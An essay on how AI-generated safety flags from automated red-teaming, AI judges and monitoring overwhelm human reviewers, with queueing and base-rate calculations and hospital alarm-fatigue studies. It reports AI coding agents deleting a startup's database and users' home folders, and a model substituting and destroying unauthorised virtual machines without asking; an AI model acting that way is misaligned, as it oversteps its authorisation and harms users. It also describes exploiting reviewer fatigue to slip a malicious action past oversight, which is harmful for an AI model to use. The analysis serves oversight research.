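# Human review capacity and the value of AI-generated safety findings

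## Flags, findings and the people who judge them

Companies that build AI systems now use other AI systems to look for faults in them. One model writes test cases, another reads the results and marks the ones that look like failures, and similar models monitor the product after release. Each mark is a flag, an automated signal that some item, such as a transcript, a piece of code or a patient's reading, may contain a problem. Security teams call their flags alerts and hospitals call theirs alarms. Producing a flag takes very little effort, but a person or another system still has to decide whether it is right and whether to act on it. For serious matters, a person usually decides.

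Review capacity is the number of flags that people can judge properly in a given time. Effective oversight is the number of serious failures that people judge correctly and act on in time. An organisation can multiply its flags within days by renting more computing power, but hiring and training reviewers takes longer. Hospitals and security teams were struggling with this problem long before AI developers met it.

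### One failure, from test to tested fix

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a coding assistant, an AI model that can read, write and delete files on a programmer's computer. The company also runs an AI tester, a separate model that looks for situations in which the assistant destroys work the user wanted to keep.

A model acting as the tester makes up a user whose disk is nearly full. This user asks the assistant to free up space but leave the folder "drafts" alone, and the tester puts the largest files in that folder. It then writes four hundred variations and runs the assistant through all of them overnight, on a sealed-off copy of a computer. People in the field call this kind of adversarial search red-teaming, or automated red-teaming when a model does it. Skilled people used to write such tests one at a time, which took far more time and labor. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming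 agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a single operator who stated goals in plain language and got 674 attacks on a Meta model in roughly three hours.

An AI judge, a model that grades the output or behaviour of another model, reads each transcript and answers a fixed question: did the assistant delete anything that the user asked it to keep? If it answers yes for sixty transcripts, the company has sixty flags before any person has read a transcript. Judges of this kind are common. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found AI scorers in over half of the tools that run tests directly. It found none with explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the AI scores were. Some of the sixty flags will be wrong. For example, in a few transcripts the assistant may have moved the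 drafts to a backup folder, which the judge counted as deleting them.

On Monday an engineer starts triage on the list, which means deciding which flags people examine, in what order and how closely. Many of the sixty look like variations of the same failure, so she groups them and picks the case that looks worst from each group. Software helps her sort, but triage has still become a larger job because there is much more to sort. Help Net Security expects triage to become the valuable skill in this kind of testing. Someone has to decide which results the team will fix, which it will accept as known risk, and which are only errors by the automated scorer.

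A flag that survives triage has to be written up as a finding, which is a claim about a specific failure with evidence that someone can check. "Possible data loss, score 8" is a flag. The finding would be that a user asked for disk space and exempted one folder, and that the assistant ran a specific command at a specific step, which emptied that folder. Models can also draft findings. In the design that *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes, a report generator takes the transcript and the judge's verdict and drafts three or four sentences, while the interface keeps human assessments separate from the machine's. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which uses an AI judge to diagnose failures in automated research, sets stricter requirements. The judge's documents must include line numbers, file names and exact values, and an automated checker penalises vague writing. The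 stated reason is that the judge itself can hallucinate, and nobody can refute its output without something to cross-check.

To confirm the problem, the engineer runs the scenario ten more times on a clean machine, and the drafts vanish in six of the runs. She reads the commands and sees that this happens because the assistant selects files by size and drops the exception. She now has a confirmed finding, meaning one that a competent reviewer has judged to be real, and it has taken her most of a morning. A model could do the reruns, but the company would then need to know how far to trust that model, which is the same difficulty that confirmation is meant to settle. CSET notes that test organisers can weigh a human tester's education, career and reputation, although these are noisy signals. They have a harder time judging an artificial tester, whose apparent knowledge of a subject often does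 not carry over into doing the task well.

The severity of a finding depends heavily on circumstances that the transcript may not show. In April 2026 a coding agent wiped the live database of PocketOS, a small software firm, together with its newer backups. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that a single command did it in nine seconds. By the agent's later account, it had assumed that the command would affect only a test copy. The firm's founder put more of the blame on the cloud provider, whose interface let one request delete data and backups without any confirmation. If the interface had required confirmation, the same mistake might have been a minor finding.

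Severity helps determine whether a finding is actionable, meaning both real and worth a response in its context. A flag can be correct without being actionable. If the tester also shows that the assistant deletes a cache that the computer rebuilds within seconds, the engineer may confirm the finding and close it. But she escalates the finding about the drafts, which means she passes it to people with the authority to change the product. AI can easily propose a severity label, but whoever answers for a team still decides whether to spend a week of its time on a problem.

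The remedy may be a patch, a new rule or more training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a coding model in February, explains that instructions as simple as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. OpenAI had observed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made mid-task. It therefore trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it left them alone. It also added instructions to the product so that the assistant would ask before proceeding, although an assistant that asks constantly is less useful. For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI dropped the extra cautious prompting and relied on training to get both restraint and independence. Models can reduce the human effort needed for a fix like this by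 generating training examples and drafting code, but people still had to choose how much caution to trade for convenience.

The last step is to retest the fix. Rerunning four hundred scenarios takes the invented company one more night of computing, but knowing that the scenarios cover the problem is harder. To check its own fix, OpenAI built a new evaluation that measures whether a model preserves the user's changes while it works. On the later version of that evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. A week after OpenAI published those results, Willison (2026) quoted the head of its Codex team, Thibault Sottiaux, on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, users had given the model full access without the usual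 protections. To create a temporary directory, the model tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and deleted the folder by mistake. Techzine reported that developers had also seen entire production databases deleted. The evaluation tested for overwritten edits, not deletions like these, so someone had to start again with a new failure.

### Three sources of flags

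The tester in the example deliberately looks for problems before release. Flags about AI systems also come from scored evaluations and from monitoring, and a flag's source affects what a reviewer can conclude from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on all three sources.

Red-teaming looks for worst-case failures. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. A hit proves that a failure is possible but gives a reviewer almost no evidence of how often ordinary users will encounter it. Hits also tend to resemble one another. *Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes a tool that feeds its most successful probes back into the search to find similar ones. This is a sensible search strategy, but it can leave a reviewer with many versions of the same problem.

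A scored evaluation, such as OpenAI's destructive-actions test, runs a fixed set of tasks under a fixed marking rule. It mainly produces a number that lets developers compare one version with the next. Individual failures are also flags, and sometimes the flags concern the test itself. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) cites PaperBench, a test of whether agents can reproduce research papers, in which a judge searches the logs for forbidden web addresses and marks suspect runs for review and disqualification. OpenAI also warns that error rates on some of its evaluations do not represent average use, because it builds them from deliberately hard cases.

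OpenAI runs a monitor over its staff's coding sessions with the model. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and assigns a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case, a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find their names in one part of the system, so it substituted three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost.

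A reviewer may not read a flag of that kind until the damage is done, so monitoring faces time pressure that pre-release testing does not. The problems are also rare. OpenAI replayed past conversations with the new model and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns would break the company's harassment policy, though it cautioned that automated labels may be imprecise for behaviour this uncommon. Precision, the share of flags that point to a real problem, determines how much of a reviewer's queue is worth reading.

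### Simon on attention

The idea that abundant information creates a shortage of something else is older than any of these tools. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions, presented it to an audience concerned with computers and public policy in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). In the extracts on the blog Conversable Economist (2015), he starts with his neighbours, who had bought their daughter two rabbits, one of each sex, and observes that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

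The price of producing information is therefore a poor guide to the resources it uses, which are mostly the recipient's time and attention. Simon's example was a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever world affairs were busy. In the passage quoted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018), the ministry replaced the machines with much faster printers, and apparently no one asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could handle the larger volume.

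Simon also offered a test for any new machine or office that handles information. It reduces the demand on other people's attention only if it absorbs more information that they previously received than it produces, or, in the wording Little reproduces in *Information and Attention*, "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". The invented company's tester does badly on this test. Its judge read four hundred transcripts and left the engineer only sixty to consider, but those transcripts would not have existed without the tester, and she received no such flags before the company installed it. The same judge could easily pass Simon's test if it sorted the bug reports she already receives from users.

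The tester can still be worth buying even if it fails the test. Simon urged his friends to include their reading time when they worked out what a newspaper cost them. The total alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions, and he allowed that the benefits perhaps still outweighed the costs. One of the sixty flags does lead to the folder of drafts, and the company would rather hear about the folder from its own tester than from a customer.

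Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who discussed Simon's talk, treated attention as a series of operations, according to Caulfield's summary. A person must recognise what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it, decide on a response, carry the response out and learn from the result. Deutsch also wanted some redundancy in the system, so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate relevant information. Automated flagging has made the recognising very easy. The later operations correspond closely to the engineer's triage, confirmation, repair and retesting, and she has had much less help with those. If flags become almost effortless to produce and the number of reviewers does not grow much, how many more serious failures will people catch and fix?

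## The bottleneck argument and its arithmetic

A pessimist would answer that, past a certain volume, people will catch hardly any more. The argument for this answer has four premises.

1. AI produces flags faster than people can judge them.
2. A flag adds oversight only if a person judges it and someone acts on the judgement.
3. Surplus flags make people worse at judging the flags they do read.
4. Sorting the surplus by machine brings back the need to trust AI, which is the need that human review exists to remove.

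The conclusion is that past some volume, producing more flags adds little effective oversight, or reduces it. The claim that extra flags add little doesn't depend on people's judgement declining, because a flag that nobody opens has no effect. The claim about sorting answers the obvious objection that another model could clear the backlog.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes a closely related argument about patent offices, courts and journals that receive AI-written submissions. Review can be substantive only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, either some items go unread or reviewers read all of them less thoroughly. The inequality applies just as well to flags, but Naito calls it an uncalibrated hypothesis, and an organisation can learn very little from it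 until someone has measured L.

### Evidence that would refute each premise

There are few good measurements of how long a judgement takes. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks), notes that no standard method exists. It assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one, based on practitioners' experience. At 30 minutes each, a thousand flags take 500 hours, a week's work for twelve or thirteen people. One red-teaming operator launched 674 attacks in about three hours, and judging them at the same rate would take 337 hours.

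The gap in speed could still close. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. But overload never happens if capacity grows by at least the same percentage each year as the load. The premise about speed would therefore fail if better tools let people judge flags ever faster without judging them worse. Evidence of this would be queue records in which the number of flags keeps rising while waiting times and the share of failures caught hold steady. Naito also limits the argument to settings where anyone may submit. A company that runs its own AI tester can turn it down, so the number of flags it receives is partly its choice. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have much less control over how many reports strangers send them.

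Some flags may do good without anyone judging them. A system can block an action automatically, and Naito excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish that an output is correct. To refute the premise about human judgement, someone would have to show that automatic responses prevented serious failures, and that wrongly blocked actions did less harm than those failures would have. One public-health team's experience supports the premise. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that the team tried statistical alerts and got tens of thousands a day, which gave reviewers little reason to stay engaged, so they went back to inspecting the data by hand. A simple rule about unusual values generated those alerts, so this is weak evidence about modern AI judges, but it is better evidence about how people respond to more alerts than they can review.

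An organisation can test on its own staff whether surplus flags make reviewers worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known failures in the review stream and measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends tracking waiting times, decision times and how often reviewers overrule the system. If reviewers caught the same share of planted failures in a long queue as in a short one, the claim that surplus flags make reviewers worse would be wrong for that team. A small increase in work may even make reviewers more accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues simulate reviewers whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). One of their example curves starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. They took the general shape from psychological research and did not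 fit it to data from people reviewing flags.

Naito argues that machine sorting relies on a probabilistic checker that itself needs checking. When a person accountable for a result approves it because an unverified checker passed it, they certify something nobody has reviewed. But people rely on smoke detectors and blood tests because someone has measured how often they fail, and they could treat an AI sorter the same way. A low miss rate on failures unlike those in the sorter's training data would refute Naito's objection, and people could measure that rate by reading a random sample of the flags the sorter discarded. This takes a lot of reading when failures are rare. Suppose a sorter discards 9,000 flags, of which 45 are real. Someone who reads 500 of them would find two or three real ones on average, too few for a reliable estimate, and at 30 minutes each the reading would take 250 hours.

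### Precision when failures are rare

Three quantities determine the precision of an unsorted queue: prevalence (the share of items that contain the problem), recall (the share of real problems the detector flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it flags).

Start with N items. The number with a real problem is N × prevalence, and the detector flags N × prevalence × recall of them. The number of harmless items is N × (1 − prevalence), and the detector wrongly flags N × (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

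precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

N cancels out. Scanning more items of the same kind with the same detector therefore leaves precision exactly where it was.

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 transcripts a week and 100 of them contain a serious failure. This rate is invented, but it is of the same order as OpenAI's estimate for harassment. The company's AI judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless transcripts. Of these 10,089 flags, 90 are real failures, which is a precision of about 0.9%.

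Reading all the flags at 30 minutes each would take about 5,000 hours a week, or 126 full-time reviewers. If the company has enough reviewers to read 1,000 flags, chosen at random, they will find about 9 of the 100 failures. The judge missed ten others, and the remaining 81 were correctly flagged, but nobody has read those flags.

The company then doubles its scanning to 2,000,000 transcripts. The judge now produces 20,178 flags, of which 180 are real, and the reviewers who read 1,000 of them still find about 9. If users were already producing two million transcripts and the company had been scanning only half, it has paid for twice as much flagging and caught nothing extra. If usage has doubled, the number of undiscovered failures has risen from 91 to 191. This rise would not show up in the weekly count of confirmed findings, which is about nine in both cases. Naito makes the same point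 about institutions in general, which observe the errors they catch and get feedback only from those.

A better judge would help most by raising fewer false flags. Perfect recall would give the reviewers about 10 failures instead of 9, while halving the false-positive rate would give them almost 18.

Security researchers have long known that when real problems are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms. If the detector flagged every intrusion record and only one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70%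 of the intrusion records, 58% would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be real even if it caught every intrusion record, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. The "base-rate fallacy" is the habit of ignoring prevalence when judging what an alarm means. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited the problem for the US Army Research Laboratory and concluded that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

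### How long flags wait

A team with enough reviewers on average can still be slow. In the simplest queueing model, flags arrive at random moments, one reviewer (or a team that works like one) takes them in order of arrival, and the time each flag needs varies randomly around an average. The mean time from a flag's arrival to its completion is then

mean time to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

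with both rates in flags per day. Multiplying by the arrival rate gives the average number of flags in the system, a relation that queueing theorists call Little's law. For a team that can judge 100 flags a day, the results are:

| Flags arriving per day | Mean time to completion | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
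| 100 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If a team can review 100 flags a day, an increase from 80 flags a day to 95 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the average time from a flag's arrival to the end of its review. Reviewers cannot save unused time from quiet hours, and a team near capacity has little spare time to catch up after a busy hour. A manager who sees reviewers idle for a fifth of the day may therefore overestimate how many more flags they can handle without long delays.

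Judging times for flags probably vary more than this model allows. A reviewer can dismiss an obvious mistake in two minutes, while the engineer in the coding-assistant example spent most of a morning on one finding. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the average wait before review starts is the average judging time multiplied by a congestion term and a variability term. The congestion term is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. The variability term is (1 + c²)/2, where c² measures how widely judging times spread around their average. The simple model corresponds to c² = 1. If a few very slow flags raised c² to 5, the average wait at 95 flags a day would triple, from 0.19 days to 0.57.

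Arrivals are uneven too, as when an overnight test run delivers all its flags at once the next morning. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) studied records of open-source software bugs and several years of security tickets from a logistics company. They found bursts of arrivals and some repairs that took far longer than the rest. They had to divide the records into periods with different arrival rates and staffing before a queue model fitted, but the model then estimated the number of people at work with 91–96% accuracy. A queue is therefore a reasonable way to think about such backlogs, although its simplest form is too optimistic.

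In the example with a million transcripts, 10,089 flags arrive each week and the team can judge 1,000. If the team discarded none, the backlog would pass 470,000 within a year and take about nine years to read. Real organisations avoid this by closing old flags unread or skimming them, so flags go unjudged instead of waiting forever as they do in the formula.

Even a short wait for human review can be too long. No reviewer could have stepped in during the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats the people who approve an agent's actions as a queue and compares their average response time with the time in which someone could still undo the action without extra cost. If the response takes longer, the human check is too slow to count as oversight. *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action by default when no operator can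 answer in time. This is safer, but when there are too few operators, people who want the agent to finish its work may be left without the result.

Queues also change how carefully people check. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that when work piles up, each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to keep the whole workflow moving will sensibly let more medium-risk items through unchecked. In their model, AI assistance can relieve an overloaded queue only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks, and if reviewing its output and repairing the errors that slip through takes less human time than doing the tasks by hand. Suppose a manual review takes 30 minutes and an AI draft takes 10 minutes to check. If one draft in ten contains an error that escapes the check and takes four hours to repair, the average time per AI draft is 34 minutes, and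 the queue gets longer.

### Setting the threshold when capacity is fixed

Many detectors give each item a score, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold above which an item becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold raises recall and also raises the false-positive rate. The textbook rule weighs the costs of the two kinds of error. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply it to security alerts: escalate an alert when its probability of being malicious is at least

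C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. For a serious AI failure, a company might put the ratio at a thousand to one, which gives a threshold of about 0.1%. The average flag in the running example has a 0.9% chance of being real, so by this rule it is well worth opening, and the company should find the 126 reviewers.

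The rule does not account for whether reviewers are available to read the flags. When capacity is fixed, the main drawback of reading one flag is that another goes unread. The table below shows four settings of a hypothetical detector run on the same million transcripts, with reviewers who can read up to 1,000 flags in random order. The third row is the running example.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision | Failures found |
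|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.02% | 240 | 17% | 40 |
| 60% | 0.09% | 960 | 6% | 60 |
| 90% | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 9 |
| 95% | 3% | 30,092 | 0.3% | 3 |

Lowering the threshold from its strictest setting helps as long as the reviewers can still read every flag. Beyond that point, it only reduces the share of real failures among the flags they read. The best setting is therefore close to the point where the flags just fill the team's capacity. Here, the judge finds 60 failures and misses 40 at that setting. The 90% setting looks better in a test of the detector, but reviewers using it find less than a sixth as many failures. If they could sort its 10,089 flags by score and read the top 1,000, they would do about as well as with the stricter threshold, so the harm comes from combining a low threshold with an unsorted queue.

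Studies with real data show the same trade-off in a milder form, because the events they predict are much more common. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die within 30 days. In one hospital dataset, finding 90% of the deaths required flagging 37 of every 100 patients, and about a quarter of the flags were right. When the model was limited to 10 flags per 100 patients, it found 52% of the deaths, and more than half of the flags were right. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* reports similar calculations for students at risk of withdrawing from a course. Flagging the highest-risk 10% of students captures 32% of those who withdraw. The next 10% adds 19 percentage points and the 10% after that adds about 12, so each additional group reviewed contains fewer of the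 students who withdraw.

*From Sentiment to Signal* recommends agreeing on the alert budget with clinical staff before training the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive-care unit scores each patient six times a day, producing 120 scores. If staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the model may flag at most 1.7% of the scores. If they also want one alert in three to be actionable, the model needs a precision of about 33%. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much of a model's benefit remains under a limit such as having only three free intensive-care beds. They find that accounting for the limit changes the best way to allocate beds. The hospital can recover some of the benefit by converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients, though false positives then do more harm. A review team could similarly borrow senior engineers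 for only the most serious flags.

### When reviewers get worse

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers judge every flag correctly. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns against the "false comfort of routing that assumes a tireless reviewer". If reviewers tire, extra flags can do harm even when the reviewers read all of them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. A guard, which is software that scores each action for risk, either lets the action run or escalates it to the reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of escalations. Each additional escalation lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

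Suppose a reviewer on this curve has a limit of 25 flags a day. On Monday she gets 25 flags, five of them real, and catches all five. On Tuesday someone lowers the threshold, and she gets 65 flags with six real ones scattered among them. Her reliability drops to 20% by the last flag and averages about 75% over the day, so she can expect to catch 4.5 of the six, fewer than on Monday. She would have needed almost seven real flags in Tuesday's queue to expect to match Monday's five.

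Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With a limit of 25, the safest guard escalated 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough to get the malicious action approved 40% of the time. Turan says that these results follow from the assumed curve and are not findings about people. The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, so real performance would probably be worse than in the simulation.

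Axelsson suspected instead that low precision would teach the security officer to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. A shorter queue will help tired reviewers, but if reviewers have learned that flags are usually wrong, discarding half of the queue at random will not restore their attention, because the remaining flags are just as likely to be wrong.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

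Nine failures a week is too high an estimate in some respects. It assumes that reviewers recognise every real failure they open, that all flags take equally long to review, that someone fixes whatever the reviewers confirm, and that the false-positive rate measured in testing holds in use. If the real rate were 2%, the reviewers would find between four and five failures a week. The company could not easily detect this, because nobody knows the true number of failures in a million transcripts.

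The example also assumes that all failures are equally serious and that each is a separate problem. The second assumption makes the bottleneck look tighter than it often is, because a company repairs faults rather than individual transcripts. Suppose the 100 failures come from only five faults in the model, with 20 transcripts each. Reviewers who read 1,000 flags at random still open only about nine real failures, but those nine will on average reveal about four of the five faults. If all 100 failures have different causes, the same week of reading leaves about 91 of them undiscovered.

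## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security teams

Turan assumed that a reviewer's reliability falls as flags accumulate, and Axelsson suspected that false alarms would lead a security officer to ignore later ones. Neither measured this in real staff, but hospitals have tried to, because patient monitors sound day and night and an unanswered alarm can be fatal. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes one such death in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody on duty in the unit that day recalled hearing them. A federal investigation concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

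### Four conditions that resemble alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in how quickly or how well people respond to alerts, caused by exposure to many alerts that need no action. A slow or missing response is weak evidence of alert fatigue, because at least four other conditions can produce the same symptom.

The simplest problem is overload, in which reviewers lack the time to open every flag, however rested they are. Some definitions of fatigue include overload. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) say that alert fatigue emerges when at least one of three measures exceeds a limit appropriate to the site: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, the share of alerts left undecided, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. By that definition, a rested, accurate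 team that leaves too many alerts undecided has alert fatigue, even though hiring more analysts would fix the problem.

People also lose vigilance during long periods of monitoring, whether or not the alerts are useful. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses on one ward responded a little more slowly with each hour of their shift. Shorter shifts might help even if every alarm were real.

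Reviewers can also miss problems because those problems are rare. In visual-search experiments, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people often overlook a target when targets seldom appear. This depends on the share of items that contain a target, so it could affect even a reviewer with a short queue.

Over-reliance on automation is nearly the opposite of alert fatigue, which leads reviewers to trust the machine too little. An over-reliant reviewer accepts the machine's verdict without checking, or assumes that an item is safe because the machine did not flag it. But alert fatigue can lead to over-reliance. Ndichu and colleagues list habits that analysts adopt when most alerts are worthless, such as suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the severity scores that their tools assign. These habits create blind spots where attackers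 can hide.

In practice these conditions occur together. In the earlier example with a million transcripts, fewer than one flag in a hundred was real, so reviewers would face too much work, a long run of useless flags and rare targets. A manager would need to test each condition separately to learn which is causing problems.

| Condition | What causes it | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
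| Alert fatigue | Many earlier alerts that needed no action | Give people the same flags after a run of useless ones and after a run of useful ones |
| Overload | More alerts than working time | Count the flags that nobody opened |
| Loss of vigilance | Long hours on the task | Compare equally hard flags in the first and last hours of a shift |
| Missed rare targets | Real problems seldom appear | Change the share of real problems and keep the number of flags the same |
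| Over-reliance | Too much trust in the machine's verdict | Plant flags that carry the wrong severity score |

### Counting the alarms

Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from the monitors in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 audible alarms of six heart-rhythm types and judged 88.8% of them false. They worked mainly from the recorded heart traces and blood-pressure readings, so their verdicts did not depend on how staff had responded.

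A few patients caused many of the alarms. One patient set off 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, because the signal from most of that patient's electrodes was weak and the software missed heartbeats that were clear in another trace. A second patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat and averaged 211 alarms an hour over six days. This patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but the fast-heart-rate alarm was set to go off above 130 and the nurse never raised the limit.

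Even the correct alarms were rarely useful. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and 502 of them were correct. In 334 of those cases, all in one patient, an implanted device had already ended the episode. Only 12 of the remaining 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. That is about one in 320 of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms, but a hospital could not simply switch the alarm off, because all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

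These counts show that staff were exposed to a great many useless alarms, but not that anyone responded worse as a result, because Drew and colleagues did not measure responses. The same is true of later counts. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that monitors in a newborn unit in Kenya recorded 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Many of those short alarms would have stopped before a busy nurse could reach the cot.

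### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured nurses' responses to alarms in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015). They put up to six cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms went off. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about patients' vital signs, 87.1% were non-actionable in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward.

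Bonafide and colleagues timed how long nurses took to enter the room or look through the window after an alarm that might have been critical went off with no clinician in the room. For each alarm, they also counted the same patient's non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Only 647 alarms qualified for this comparison. The times below are in minutes.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Median response | Time by which nurses had answered 90% of alarms | Response time in the statistical model |
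|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 7.7 |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 11.5 |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

In the model, response times roughly doubled or tripled between the lowest and highest exposure. In the raw data, however, the median response on the ward was fastest after the most alarms, and the delay appeared only among the slowest responses. The highest-exposure group was also the smallest, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and its modelled response times were not reliably different from those of the middle group.

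Bonafide and colleagues said only that their result was consistent with alarm fatigue. Their sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how ill the child was. A nurse with two very sick patients will hear more alarms from each and have less time to answer them, so overload alone could produce the same pattern.

The same group then ran a larger study at the same hospital, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, and this time could account for several factors at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time, but other factors did. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, against 10.6 for those with more than two. Nurses took 11.7 minutes when the child's family was in the room and 6.3 when it was not. Those with less than a year's experience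 took half as long as the others.

The best-known hospital finding in favour of alert fatigue disappeared when the same investigators looked again with more data. This doesn't refute alert fatigue, since almost every nurse on such a ward works amid useless alarms, and a study cannot easily detect the effect of something that hardly varies. The two-hour window may also be too short. If nurses learned in their first month that alarms seldom matter, they would learn nothing new from two more hours of false ones.

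Other figures from the study support the idea that nurses learn what to expect from an alarm. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, about one in 235. Nurses reached the room in 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm from that patient had needed intervention, and in 10.7 minutes if none had. They answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the average response to an actionable alarm took less than a minute, which suggested that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. According to the study, nurses judge by intuition how likely an alarm is to mean a threat to life, and respond faster when they think a threat is more likely.

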